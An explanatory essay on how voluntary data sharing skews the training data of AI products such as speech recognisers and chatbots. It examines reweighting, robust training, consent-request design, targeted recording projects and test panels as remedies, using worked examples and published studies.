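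*Who Trains Matters* (Morishita, 2026) separates this process into two stages. Enrolment depends on consent, the type of device and its software. Participation in each round of training then depends on things like battery level, network connection and local time. A user's propensity is the probability of enrolling multiplied by the probability of participating once enrolled.

Suppose A has 800,000 users and B has 200,000, and that 30% of A's users and 10% of B's enrol. If half of A's enrolled phones and a fifth of B's are available in a given round, the server receives 120,000 updates from A and 4,000 from B. B then supplies 3.2% of the updates, although it has 7.7% of the enrolled phones and 20% of the users. Giving more weight to phones that are rarely available would raise B's share to 7.7%, but not to 20%.

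Morishita proves that correcting only for participation can leave an error that further training won't remove. The bound on this error grows with the square of the mistake in the weights, and is larger when users' data would pull the model in different directions. In simulations with artificial data, correcting for both participation and the system's selection brought the model close to the one that best served the whole population. If the company has only population totals, such as the proportion of users in each region, it can weight enrolled users to match them. In the simulations, this helped when the totals were accurate but could become unreliable when they weren't.

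Users may also opt out because the model works badly for them. *FLOSS* (Goetze, Felten and colleagues, 2025) describes a federated system designed to correct for this. The server regularly polls users on their satisfaction, estimates how satisfaction affects their willingness to contribute, and selects contributors so that types of user who are less willing to contribute count for more. In a simulated classification task, adding more users did not make up for the missing ones, but the correction brought accuracy close to what it would have been if everyone had contributed.

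The correction assumes that a user's data affects participation only through satisfaction. It also needs a device characteristic, such as processing power, that is related to satisfaction but doesn't itself determine whether the user takes part. Either assumption could fail for a voice assistant. Someone might be happy with its transcripts and still refuse to take part because they discuss their health at home, and a phone may drop out because its processor is slow.

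## Can reweighting or robust training correct the skew?

A company can keep the same sample of volunteers but change how much each recording counts in training. If it knows which users rarely share data, it can give their recordings more weight. Otherwise, it can train the model to do better on whichever recordings it handles worst. Both approaches can give an underrepresented group more influence over the next model, but only through recordings that its members shared.

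### Counting rare volunteers more

*Inverse probability weighting* divides each example's error by the user's propensity. If eᵢ is a user's propensity and ℓᵢ is the model's error on their recording, the estimated mean error across all *N* users is

(1/*N*) × Σ ℓᵢ/eᵢ

where the sum covers only people who consented. Someone with a propensity of 10% has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in the sum and counts ten times if they do, so on average they count once. The corrective weights in active learning follow the same logic, except that the company chose those probabilities itself and must estimate these.

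In the larger invented example, 30% of 800,000 users in group A and 10% of 200,000 in group B consent. The raw weights are 1/0.3 and 1/0.1, or 3.3 and 10. Multiplying both by the overall consent rate of 26% makes the average weight 1, with each recording from A weighted 0.87 and each from B weighted 2.6. Group B then has 20% of the total weight, which matches its share of users.

*Post-stratification* starts from population totals instead. The company averages the errors within each group of volunteers and combines the averages by each group's share of users:

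estimated mean = Σ (*N*ₖ/*N*) × (average among volunteers in group *k*)

For word error rate (WER), this gives the 8.0% calculated earlier for all users, instead of the volunteers' 7.4%. When the propensity to opt in depends only on group, the two methods give the same result. Post-stratification needs volunteers in every group, which becomes difficult when groups combine age, region and first language.

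Unequal weights make estimates noisier. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*²

The effective sample size here is about 214,000, so the weighted average of the 260,000 recordings is roughly as precise as one from a random sample of 214,000. If only 0.1% of group B consented, each of its 200 recordings would get a weight of 240, and the effective sample size would fall to about 4,900. Developers often cap large weights for this reason, accepting some bias to get steadier results.

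How much weighting helps B depends on why the model serves B badly. In the example of a model with one adjustable setting, B's error was 0.85 under opt-in, and weighting lowers it to 0.64, the same as with a representative sample. But weighting only restores B's influence on the model and adds no information about B, so it doesn't help if B's errors come from a shortage of recordings. B still has only 20,000 of them, and the WER formula used earlier gives 12.1% however much each one counts.

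Reweighting helps more clearly with preference data. In the chatbot example where group A made up 45% of users, answer X won 63% of the comparisons under opt-in, although most users preferred Y. Weighting group A's comparisons by 0.63 and group B's by 1.9 brings X's share back to 47%, so Y wins.

### What the company has to know

Reweighting can work only if every kind of user has some chance of appearing in the data. Microsoft, for example, excludes Copilot users in Nigeria from training, and reweighting the remaining data can't make up for their missing conversations.

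The data must also be missing at random, given the traits the company records. Suppose a quarter of group B has a strong accent, and these users consent less often than the rest:

| Group B | Users | Consent rate | Volunteers | WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong accent | 50,000 | 4% | 2,000 | 22% |
| Other users | 150,000 | 12% | 18,000 | 8.8% |
| All | 200,000 | 10% | 20,000 | 12.1% |

The volunteers' average WER is 10.1% because only a tenth of them have the strong accent. If a company records who belongs to B but not who has the accent, it will give all 20,000 volunteers the same weight, and its estimate for B will stay at 10.1%.

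Even if the company knew the volunteers' accents, it would still need to know how common the accent is among users who refused, or at least among all users. Otherwise, it couldn't tell whether 2,000 volunteers with the accent were too many or too few.

### UK Biobank

The best measured case is UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 British volunteers. It invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres, and 5.5% took part. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, compared the volunteers with a 5% sample of the census, which had a 95% response rate. They restricted the census sample to the ages and areas that UK Biobank had invited, then used traits recorded in both sources, such as age, education, housing and self-reported health, to estimate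 each volunteer's probability of taking part.

| | Census | Volunteers | Volunteers after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own their home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Report poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Have a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |

The volunteer sample also distorted the relationships between traits. Older volunteers were slightly less likely than younger ones to report poor health, while the census showed the opposite. Across a set of relationships between yes-or-no traits, weighting removed 87% of the bias on average.

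That figure is somewhat inflated, because the traits in each relationship also helped determine the weights. When van Alten and colleagues left both traits out of the weights, the reduction was about 69%. The lower figure is a better guide for an AI company, since no census records how often a voice assistant mishears people. It may still be too high for speech, because traits such as housing and education probably predict health better than they predict pronunciation.

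Weighting reduced precision, leaving an average effective sample size of about 157,000, or 32% of the original. It also changed some results that nobody could check against the census. The estimated death rate of physically inactive volunteers, compared with that of people who exercised for more than 7.5 hours a week, was 1.34 times as high before weighting and 2.03 times as high after. The researchers acknowledge that unrecorded traits such as personality may also affect who volunteers.

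*Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* weighted UK Biobank volunteers using 14 traits. The weighting mostly changed the size of the estimated genetic effects rather than their direction. It also increased the standard errors, which made new genetic links harder to find.

### When consent depends on something unrecorded

Estimated propensities can be wrong. A *doubly robust* estimate offers some protection by combining them with a second model, which predicts each user's outcome from recorded traits:

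estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ [*m*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/*e*ᵢ]

Here *m*ᵢ is the predicted WER for user *i*, *y*ᵢ is the actual WER, and *R*ᵢ is 1 if the user consented and 0 otherwise. The formula starts with predictions for all users and corrects them using the prediction errors for users who consented.

Suppose the company now knows every B user's accent. If it wrongly predicts a WER of 10% for everyone but has the right propensities, 4% and 12%, the correction adds 2.1 points and the estimate is 12.1%. If it wrongly gives everyone a propensity of 10% but predicts the two WERs correctly, there are no prediction errors to correct and the estimate is again 12.1%. If it makes both errors, the estimate is 10.1%. The method therefore still works if one of the two models is wrong. It doesn't help if the company never recorded accents, because both models would then leave them out.

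*Selection models* try to estimate the effect of the unrecorded trait. The economist James Heckman developed the best-known version in the 1970s. It assumes that a person's willingness to share and their outcome follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. Then

average among volunteers = true average + ρσλ

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and λ depends on the consent rate. At a consent rate of 10%, λ is 1.75, and at 30% it is 1.16.

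To estimate ρσ, the company needs something that changes consent without changing how people speak. It could randomly assign users to see one of two versions of a consent request. Suppose 10% of B agree to one version and 30% to the other, and the volunteers' average WERs are 10.35% and 10.94%. WER is 0.59 points higher in the second group and λ is 0.59 lower, so ρσ must be −1. B's true average WER is therefore 10.35 + 1.75, or 12.1%.

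This result relies heavily on the assumption of bell curves, and without a randomised request or something similar, it would depend on that assumption almost entirely. WER cannot fall below zero, and a few people may have extremely high rates, so the correction could be far off.

A company can also calculate *bounds* on the possible answers. Suppose 10% of B's users consent, and 15% of those volunteers have a WER above 20%. The share of all B's users with a WER above 20% could then be anywhere from 1.5%, if no refusers do, to 91.5%, if all of them do. These worst-case bounds, which the economist Charles Manski developed, make no assumption about refusers, but at such a low consent rate they are so wide that they are nearly useless.

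It is more practical to calculate how different the refusers would have to be from the volunteers to overturn a conclusion. Suppose A's true WER is 7.0% and B's volunteers average 10.1%. The gap would disappear only if B's refusers averaged about 6.7%, a third lower than B's volunteers. If that seems implausible, the company can conclude that the gap is real without knowing its exact size.

### Why a large network may ignore its weights

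These methods correct estimates of an average, but weighting is less reliable for training a neural network. A simple model has to make mistakes somewhere, and the weights affect where. A large network can sometimes get every training example right, which leaves no mistakes to trade off.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 pictures of each. They gave one animal up to 256 times as much weight as the other. Early in training, the weighting clearly affected how many new pictures the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had largely disappeared. It also faded when they deliberately mislabelled 5% of the pictures, because the network could memorise the wrong labels too.

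The mathematics of a common type of loss helps to explain this. Let *z* be the margin by which the network gets an example right, and suppose the loss is roughly e^(−*z*). Each recording from B has three times the weight of one from A, and

3e^(−*z*) = e^(−(*z* − 1.1))

so the extra weight is equivalent to requiring an extra margin of 1.1. Training keeps increasing the margins, and once they reach 50, another 1.1 makes little difference. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, give a formal account of how the effect fades.

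A later paper, *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), proposes losses that shrink more slowly as the margin grows. If the loss is 1/*z*, for instance, an example with triple the weight needs three times the margin to have the same weighted loss, so the effect of weighting doesn't fade as margins increase. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022), Zhai, Dan and colleagues prove that many methods that repeatedly adjust the weights during training also end up close to average-loss training when the network is large enough.

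Developers can preserve some of the effect of reweighting by penalising large parameter values or by stopping training early. *Contextures* (2025) concludes that reweighting needs either a strong form of one of these measures or a different loss function. Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples changed the network's predictions even when weighting didn't. A company could therefore keep only 80,000 of A's 240,000 recordings to restore the 80:20 split. Under the invented formula, A's WER would rise from 7.0% to 8.5%, and B's would stay at 12.1%.

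The problem may be less serious in practice than the 1,000-pass experiment suggests. When Byrd and Lipton adapted the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to lose their effect, and developers typically adapt BERT for only three or four. Weights also stay relevant when ratings conflict, because no model, however large, can fit both judgements if two people rank the same two answers to the same prompt in opposite orders.

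### Robust training without group labels

A company often doesn't know which users belong to an under-served group. Hashimoto and colleagues, whose model of shrinking groups is described above, proposed distributionally robust optimization (DRO) for this situation. DRO minimises the worst average error over every mix of users within a certain distance of the observed mix, rather than the error on the observed mix alone.

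They measure the distance between the observed mix, *P*, and another mix, *Q*, with the chi-square divergence:

D(*Q*‖*P*) = ∫ (d*Q*/d*P* − 1)² d*P*

For each kind of example, this divergence takes the ratio of its frequency in *Q* to its frequency in *P*, subtracts 1 and squares the result, then averages over *P*. Under opt-in, B supplies 1/13 of the recordings. In a mix containing only B's recordings, the ratio is 13 for B and 0 for A, so the divergence is (1/13) × 12² + (12/13) × 1² = 12.

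The *chi-square ball* of radius *r* contains every mix with a divergence of at most *r*. If the ball includes the mix made only of B, then B's average error can't be higher than the worst average error in the ball. Reducing that worst error therefore lowers the upper limit on B's error, even if nobody knows who is in B. For a group that supplies a fraction α of the data, Hashimoto and colleagues set the radius at (1/α − 1)², which here is 144. This example needs only 12, so the guarantee holds, but training must also limit error on many mixes that will never occur.

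Searching through every mix would be impractical, but the worst error is also equal to the lowest value, over all thresholds η, of

√(1 + *r*) × √(mean of (ℓ − η)₊²) + η

where (ℓ − η)₊ is the amount by which an example's loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. (Hashimoto and colleagues print an extra factor of 2 before *r*. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, give the constant without it, which is correct for this definition of the ball.)

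In this version, often called the dual, examples with losses below the threshold have no influence on training. The influence of the other examples grows with how far their losses exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 6, an example with a loss of 12 counts six times as much as one with a loss of 7. The developer can train the model with several thresholds and keep the one that gives the lowest bound. The only assumption the developer has to make about groups is how small the smallest one might be.

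### The autocomplete experiment

Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO with 1,000 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They used about 366,000 tweets that earlier researchers had classified as African American English or Standard American English. They trained five simple autocomplete systems with average-loss training and five with DRO, varying the share of African American English tweets from 10% to 90%. Each participant used one system to copy ten tweets in one of the two dialects, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it.

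The researchers then simulated how the mix of users would change over time. In the minority group, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 with average-loss training to 4.0 with DRO, and retention rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both fell slightly in the Standard American English group.

This is useful evidence because real people judged the systems, but it doesn't show that DRO kept African American users from leaving. The researchers assigned dialects without regard to how participants wrote, and measured "retention" with a yes-or-no question. Participants' comments suggest they particularly valued help with slang, which the training loss didn't fully reflect. The autocomplete systems were also far simpler than a modern language model, because they predicted each word only from the one before it.

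### Noisy recordings look like badly served users

DRO gives more influence to examples with high losses, whatever the reason for the loss. Suppose 12,000 of A's recordings have a television in the background and a loss of 60, the rest of A's have a loss of 5, and B's recordings have a loss of 12. With a radius of 144, the threshold rises to 60, and all the influence goes to the recordings with the television and none to group B.

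Zhai and colleagues showed this sensitivity in *DORO* with data used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. DRO was less accurate than average-loss training, and its accuracy fluctuated. After the researchers removed the 1,000 hardest of 5,049 training examples, DRO became accurate and stable. Flipping 20% of the remaining labels made DRO inaccurate and unstable again but only slightly affected average-loss training.

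The paper's remedy, also called DORO, ignores a small fraction of the examples with the highest losses at each step and applies DRO to the rest. The paper compares the methods on the reoffending data, photographs of celebrities labelled by hair colour, and online comments labelled as toxic or harmless.

| Accuracy for the worst-served group | Average-loss training | Chi-square DRO | Chi-square DORO |
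|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | 68.8% | 67.3% | 69.2% |
| Hair colour | 53.9% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| Toxic comments | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.2% |

The gains over average-loss training are large only for hair colour, and there DRO lowered average accuracy from 95% to 84%. For speech, DORO, like confidence filters, may ignore recordings of people with the strongest accents. DRO doesn't need group labels for training, but Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the best version of each model and found that choosing well without them was very hard.

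### Robust training when the groups are known

*Group DRO* uses group labels throughout. It calculates the average loss for each group and minimises the highest one. In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight and keeps increasing the weights of groups with high losses. One noisy recording has less effect because the method uses group averages.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found that large networks caused the same problem for group DRO as for ordinary weighting. When a network trained to classify hair colour fitted nearly all its training data, group DRO and average-loss training both reached only 41.1% accuracy for the worst-served group. With early stopping, group DRO reached 88.3% and average-loss training 25.0%.

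In a separate comparison, the researchers tuned each method and also tested weighting that gave every group equal influence.

| Accuracy for the worst-served group | Average-loss training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

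Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The tasks tested suit the method well because each contains a misleading shortcut, such as identifying a water bird by its water background. Groups of speakers may differ in ways that suit the method less well.

Group DRO can fail in speech recognition. In *CTC-DRO*, Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) trained speech recognisers on sets of languages using a common loss that tends to be higher for longer recordings. Many of the Spanish recordings were long, so group DRO gave Spanish a large weight even though it was among the languages the system transcribed best. Group DRO produced a higher error than ordinary training on the worst-served language in 7 of 14 comparisons, and a higher average error in all 14.

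The modified method calculates each group's loss from roughly equal amounts of audio. It also slows the growth of a group's weight once that weight is large, so that one language cannot dominate the training. This version lowered the error for the worst-served language in every set. The biggest improvement was for Cantonese, where the character error rate fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, a relative reduction of 47.1%. An error rate of 51.4% is still far too high for most uses.

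Results for accents are mixed. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) adapted OpenAI's Whisper and Meta's Seamless to English conversations, grouping speakers into 26 accents. Its combined method added group DRO and two other techniques to average-loss training.

| Average WER across accents | Average-loss training | Group DRO | Combined method |
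|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 26.7% | 33.3% | 24.1% |
| Seamless-large | 29.4% | 28.1% | 27.1% |
| Seamless-medium | 40.5% | 26.8% | 29.0% |

On Whisper-large, group DRO also widened the gap between the best-served and worst-served accents from 30.1 to 37.6 points, while the combined method left it nearly unchanged at 30.8. Whisper-large had an average WER of 58.3% before any of this training, and ordinary training on accented conversations more than halved it. Having suitable speech to train on therefore mattered much more than how the researchers weighted it.

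Chatbot researchers are also trying alternatives to reweighting. One common training method generates several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above average. If people in group B tend to give lower scores, even their favourite answer could fall below the average across everyone. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes comparing each answer's reward with those from the same preference group. This could preserve B's preferences without changing how often B appears in the data, but the developer has to know which preferences belong to the same group.

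### Treating refusal as information

A model can also use the fact that someone refused to share data. Lin's markers for withheld data removed much of the bias in a company's average price, but such markers can disadvantage people who refuse.

*I Prefer Not To Say* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a health insurer that offers customers a fitness app. Three customers live in the same state and have the same basic plan. Two share their fitness scores and have treatment costs of $3,000 and $5,000. The third doesn't share and has costs of $64,000. A model trained on data that records who declined to share learns to predict $64,000 for similar customers who don't share, whereas the average for customers with that state and plan is $24,000.

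The $64,000 prediction may be more accurate on average for customers who decline to share, which is why ordinary training produces it. Leemann and colleagues object that it uses information those customers chose not to provide. Under their rule, the model should give a customer who declines the single prediction that best fits everyone with the same basic details, including those who shared more. For customers who do share, it can use the extra information.

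Their remedy copies each sharer's record and deletes the optional information from the copy. The insurer's training data then contains three records without a fitness score, with costs of $3,000, $5,000 and $64,000. For customers without a score, the model learns to predict the average of these costs, $24,000. Any kind of model can train on the expanded data.

The researchers tested the remedy on eight datasets, simulating refusals in six of them. In the reoffending data, a model using only basic details gave 51.2% of non-sharers a favourable prediction. Adding the optional information and the pattern of refusals reduced this to 32.9%, and the remedy brought it back to 51.3%. In a test where people shared only when it helped them, the overall error rate was 42.9% with basic details alone, 40.9% with the remedy and 36.7% with the shared data but no remedy. The remedy therefore kept only about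 a third of the improvement that the shared data made possible.

*Participatory Personalization in Classification* sets a related standard, that people who opt out should do at least as well as they would under a generic model trained without the personal information. Guessing the missing information can violate this standard, even when the guess is correct. In one of the paper's examples, a personalised model misclassifies all 24 older women, while the generic model classifies them all correctly. Correctly guessing that someone who opted out is an older woman would therefore give her a wrong prediction instead of a right one.

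Both standards apply most naturally to predictions about people, such as their medical costs or risk of illness. Like Lin's markers, Leemann and colleagues' remedy works only if the company knows the outcomes of people who refuse. An insurer knows these outcomes, but the developer of a speech recogniser doesn't.

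## Would asking for data differently give a fairer sample?

Reweighting and robust training work with the recordings people have already shared. A company can also change who shares, by rewording its consent request or by paying for recordings from people who are underrepresented in its data. Rewording is cheaper, but the wording that collects the most data can produce a more skewed sample.

### What people charge for their Facebook data

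Lin and Strulov-Shlain recruited their 5,028 Facebook users in early 2022, 2,010 through Facebook adverts and 3,018 through Prolific. They asked each person to put a price on sharing five things with researchers and advertisers: their profile page, their posts, their likes, their list of friends and followers, and the answers they had just given to a survey.

Participants said yes or no to each price on a list, then typed the exact amount they wanted. A computer had already drawn an offer between $0 and $95, and each participant had a 2% chance of having one of their answers carried out. In that case, if their price was no higher than the offer, they sent in the data and received the full offer. It was best to answer truthfully, because naming too high a price could lose them an offer they would have accepted, and naming too low a price could commit them to one they would have refused.

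The researchers randomly varied the list's default answer and price range. The default was a pre-selected "yes" (opt-out), a pre-selected "no" (opt-in) or no pre-selected answer (active choice). The price range was either $0 to $50 or $50 to $100. It acted as a *price anchor*, a hint about what the data might be worth, but didn't limit what people could type or affect the computer's offer.

In the version published in 2025, Lin and Strulov-Shlain report that an opt-out default lowered people's prices by 22% compared with opt-in, and that the low anchor lowered them by 37% compared with the high one. These figures are coefficients from a model of log prices, and the exact reductions are about 20% and 31%. Prices under active choice were between those under opt-in and opt-out. The low anchor also made some people less willing to sell. Participants refused to sell at any price in 21.2% of answers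 when they saw the low anchor, compared with 15.5% when they saw the high one.

The people who asked the lowest prices for their data were younger, poorer and less educated, and tended to click on more Facebook adverts. These traits also predicted a stronger response to the wording of the request. But when the researchers separated the effects of the anchor and the default, only the anchor had more effect on people with low prices (a correlation of −0.46). The default had a proportionally similar effect on people with high and low prices (−0.04). The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that an opt-out default by itself skews a sample.

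### When more data makes a worse sample

Suppose poorer users already share their data more readily than richer ones. If a new way of asking lowers the payment everyone would accept, but lowers it most for poorer users, the company collects more data and the sample skews further toward poorer users. The company may then reduce its offer because data has become cheaper, and lose some of the richer users who would have accepted the old offer.

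The skew eventually shrinks, as described earlier, once nearly everybody in the readier group has agreed. In the invented voice assistant with 800,000 users in group A and 200,000 in group B, three versions of a request might have these results:

| Request | A's consent rate | B's consent rate | B's share of recordings | B's WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 10% | 7.7% | 12.1% |
| More persuasive | 60% | 15% | 5.9% | 10.8% |
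| Most persuasive | 95% | 70% | 15.6% | 7.7% |

The second request makes the skew worse but improves the recogniser for B, because B supplies 10,000 more recordings. B's smaller share harms it if a single model has to compromise between the groups. In the earlier example of a model with one adjustable setting, B's error would rise from 0.85 to 0.89 under the second request and fall to 0.71 under the third.

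Lin and Strulov-Shlain used participants' prices to simulate whose data a company would get with each combination of default and anchor, at offers from $25 to $90. An opt-out default with the low anchor always collected the most data. In their 2023 draft, they calculate that switching from that combination to the least biased one, without changing the offer, reduced bias by an average of 46.5% and the volume of data by 7.7%.

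The 2024 draft replaces those two averages with a ratio. At the median, the percentage reduction in bias was 4.76 times the percentage loss of volume. Allowing for changes in the offer, the researchers conclude that a company should switch unless the value of its data is at least 28 times as sensitive to volume as to bias. The difference between the two combinations was largest when few people shared. At high offers, the same combination often had both the most data and the least bias.

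These figures describe the people in the sample, and the researchers did not train a model to see who would benefit. Their main measure of bias averages age, income, education and other traits into one index, so a sample that is too young and too rich could look balanced. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept and don't expect the exact numbers to hold elsewhere.

A company could reduce bias further by showing different requests to different people. In the 2023 draft, this cut bias by 71.4% and the volume of data by 9.0%. The method works by encouraging some groups to share and discouraging others, so a developer short of recordings from an under-served group would put the most pressure on that group.

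### Recording the people who are missing

A better-worded request can't collect speech that people don't use with the product. Heldreth (2023) reports in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that recordings from Google's products rarely contain natural African American English because many Black users adjust how they talk to voice assistants. Google's privacy rules also limit what it can collect.

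Researchers from Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., instead went to the speakers by holding events in several cities. Local Black panellists discussed technology, and the audience could ask awkward questions about privacy. The researchers then invited the audience to spend three weeks contributing recordings.

In June 2025, Howard University released a dataset of more than 600 hours of speech from 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and controls the licences. For now, it is sharing the recordings only with researchers and institutions within historically Black colleges and universities, and it will consider other applicants later. Google, which funded the project, can already use the recordings to improve its products. Speakers who use another company's speech recogniser may have to wait longer to benefit.

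The release doesn't report any improvement in accuracy. In *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE*, Akomoize, Aryal and Washington, also at Howard, describe training existing recognisers further on a collection of more than 200 hours of African American speech. They say this is reducing errors, but the work is unfinished and they give no figures.

The Speech Accessibility Project, run by the University of Illinois, has published clearer results. It collects speech from people with conditions such as Parkinson's disease, cerebral palsy and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which can cause *dysarthria*, or difficulty controlling the muscles used to speak. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 2008 and 2023, the largest suitable public collection of such speech in English had only 22 hours from 16 people. In that time,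 the lowest speech recognition error rates fell to a third of their earlier level for dysarthric speech and a fifth for other speech.

The challenge gave teams data from a collection of about 415 hours of speech from 524 people. OpenAI's Whisper-large-v2, without further training, had a word error rate of 17.8% on the final test. The best team achieved 8.1% by training an NVIDIA recogniser on the new recordings, splitting long recordings into sentences and averaging several versions of the model. Twelve of the 22 teams beat Whisper, so having the data did not guarantee an improvement.

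Even this collection was skewed. The project made most of the recordings while recruiting only people with Parkinson's disease, who supplied 73.4% of the training speech. Across the five most accurate systems, average WER was 10.1% for people with Parkinson's disease and 7.4% for people with ALS. The test included too few people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a past stroke for Zheng and colleagues to analyse separately.

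Other results support this. The Speech Accessibility Project's *Automatic speech recognition learned to understand people with Parkinson's disease* (2024) describes a recogniser trained on 151 hours of these recordings, which transcribed similar speech 30% more accurately than one trained without them. The project says Microsoft has announced accuracy gains of 18% to 60%. A Microsoft engineer told the project (2025) that the company adjusted its training so that accuracy for typical speech stayed the same or improved slightly.

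The Speech Accessibility Project's terms are more open than Howard's, but its sponsors (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) receive the recordings before other companies and researchers who sign its data agreement. The project's *Conduct research through the project* lists a current package of 1,090 hours from about 1,130 people. Participants receive gift cards, and the project removes identifying details before sharing their recordings, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. If someone later withdraws, the project emails everyone using the data and tells them to remove that person's recordings, according to its *FAQ on using our data*.

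Newer projects are much broader. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), which introduces Meta's recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, describes three:

- African Next Voices, led by institutions in Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria, aims to record tens of thousands of hours in up to 20 African languages.
- A fund for Mozilla's Common Voice has helped more than 170 new language communities to join, more than doubling the number taking part.
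- An initiative by Lanfrica and Naijavoices has created datasets for 11 African languages, including Igala, Urhobo and Central Kanuri.

All of these projects still rely on volunteers. Someone who comes to a public event about AI, or hears about a project from a patients' organisation, may be easier to understand than someone who does neither. Targeted collection can fill a large gap in the training data without representing everyone in the group.

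### A separate panel for testing

Developers shouldn't use targeted collections as their only test. Zheng and colleagues kept the training and test speakers separate, but all the speakers joined through the same project, so the 8.1% error rate applies to people like those volunteers. The rate might be higher for people whose speech is so severely affected that they never signed up.

A developer needs to recruit a separate test panel, regardless of people's data settings. It should invite people at random within each group of users, pay them well and record the ordinary requests they make on their own devices. If it doesn't know its users' accents or ages, it could ask a survey firm to find participants and record those traits with their permission. The developer should never train on the recordings, because the model might then do better on the panel than on other users.

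The panel can be fairly small. If WER varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points, testing 1,000 people in each of two groups would give the gap between their average WERs a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 points. Testing the old and new models on the same recordings measures the change in that gap more precisely. If the change in a person's WER has a standard deviation of 4 points, the margin of error for the change in the gap is about 0.35 points.

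Some people will refuse even when the company pays them. The resulting error is

(1 − participation rate) × (average among refusers − average among participants)

In an earlier example, 10% of group B shared data, and the volunteers' average WER was 1.5 points below the average for the whole group. That means volunteers and refusers differed by about 1.7 points. If 60% of those invited joined the panel and that difference stayed the same, the error would fall to about 0.7 points.

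For each group, the company should therefore publish how many people it invited and how many took part, along with the consent rate and WER. A low WER would then look less reassuring if only a fifth of those invited had taken part.

### Fairness audits need volunteers too

Testing for unequal treatment may require information, such as ethnicity or sexual orientation, that people are even less willing to share than their voices. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (He, Jahangirirad and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 833 job seekers in Europe about sharing such information to check hiring software for bias.

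The survey described audits that use *multi-party computation*, which lets organisations calculate a result together without revealing the underlying data to each other. In the version He and colleagues explain, a trusted third party splits a person's answer into two shares by adding a random number to it for one and subtracting the same number for the other. If the answer is coded as 1 and the random number is 7, the shares are 8 and −6. The employer holds one share and the third party holds the other. The shares average to 1, and software can use the average to calculate each group's interview rate without showing it to either holder. People still have to trust the third party, because it handles the original answer when it makes the shares.

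When participants ranked the features of an audit directly, they put privacy first, especially what information the audit collected and how it protected them. When they chose between complete scenarios, the audit's purpose and the payment mattered more. They trusted research centres more than companies. Surprisingly, they were more willing to take part when an audit asked for more information or used it more widely, perhaps because they thought such an audit would do more for fairness.

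Different people also respond to different appeals. Participants who were already open to sharing data cared more about the fairness goal, while those who actively protected their privacy paid more attention to the risks. An invitation that mentions only fairness could therefore recruit mostly people who share data anyway. The participants made simulated choices and gave no sensitive data for a real audit, so the study can't show how inaccurate such an audit would be.

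An invented example shows that the error could be large. Suppose an employer interviews 400 of 1,000 male applicants and 300 of 1,000 female applicants. Half of the men share their data, whether or not they got an interview. So do half of the women who got one, but only 30% of the women who didn't. The audit then has data from 500 men, 200 of whom got interviews, and 360 women, 150 of whom did. Its interview rates are 40% for men and 42% for women, although the real rate is 10 points higher for men.

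Multi-party computation would calculate those rates accurately, but they would still be misleading. *Differential privacy*, another form of protection, adds random noise to the results, which makes small samples harder to use. He and colleagues cite research in which fairness measures were reliable with 1,000 people at one level of protection but needed more than 5,000 when the protection was ten times as strict.

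### Should silence count as a yes?

The best argument for opt-out is that it keeps data from people who never answer a consent request, and at Michigan those people were the main source of the skew. But a developer can't tell how many of them would have agreed.

Farronato and colleagues show that people can badly misunderstand a default. Their participants installed a browser extension that varied the cookie banners they saw during a week of browsing. Many closed the banner without choosing, and many wrongly believed that this meant refusing cookies. Hiding the "reject" button behind extra clicks strongly affected what people chose, while changing the colours or order of the buttons had little effect.

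The researchers estimate that the banner that benefits users most shows every option clearly and treats closing it as acceptance. A single browser setting covering every website would be better still because it saves so much time. But they recommend acceptance as the default because most participants accepted cookies when the choice was clear. People may feel differently about AI training, which made most respondents to the DuckDuckGo survey uncomfortable. If most people refused when given a clear choice, the same reasoning would favour opt-in.

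Others argue that people should be able to refuse without penalty. Meta, for example, was charging European users €12.99 in 2024 to use its platform without sharing data, according to Lin and Strulov-Shlain. A price like this could leave the people least able to pay over-represented in the data. The penalty is harder to remove when it is a less accurate recogniser. Even if a company treats everybody equally, people in group B may get worse transcripts because others in their group refused.

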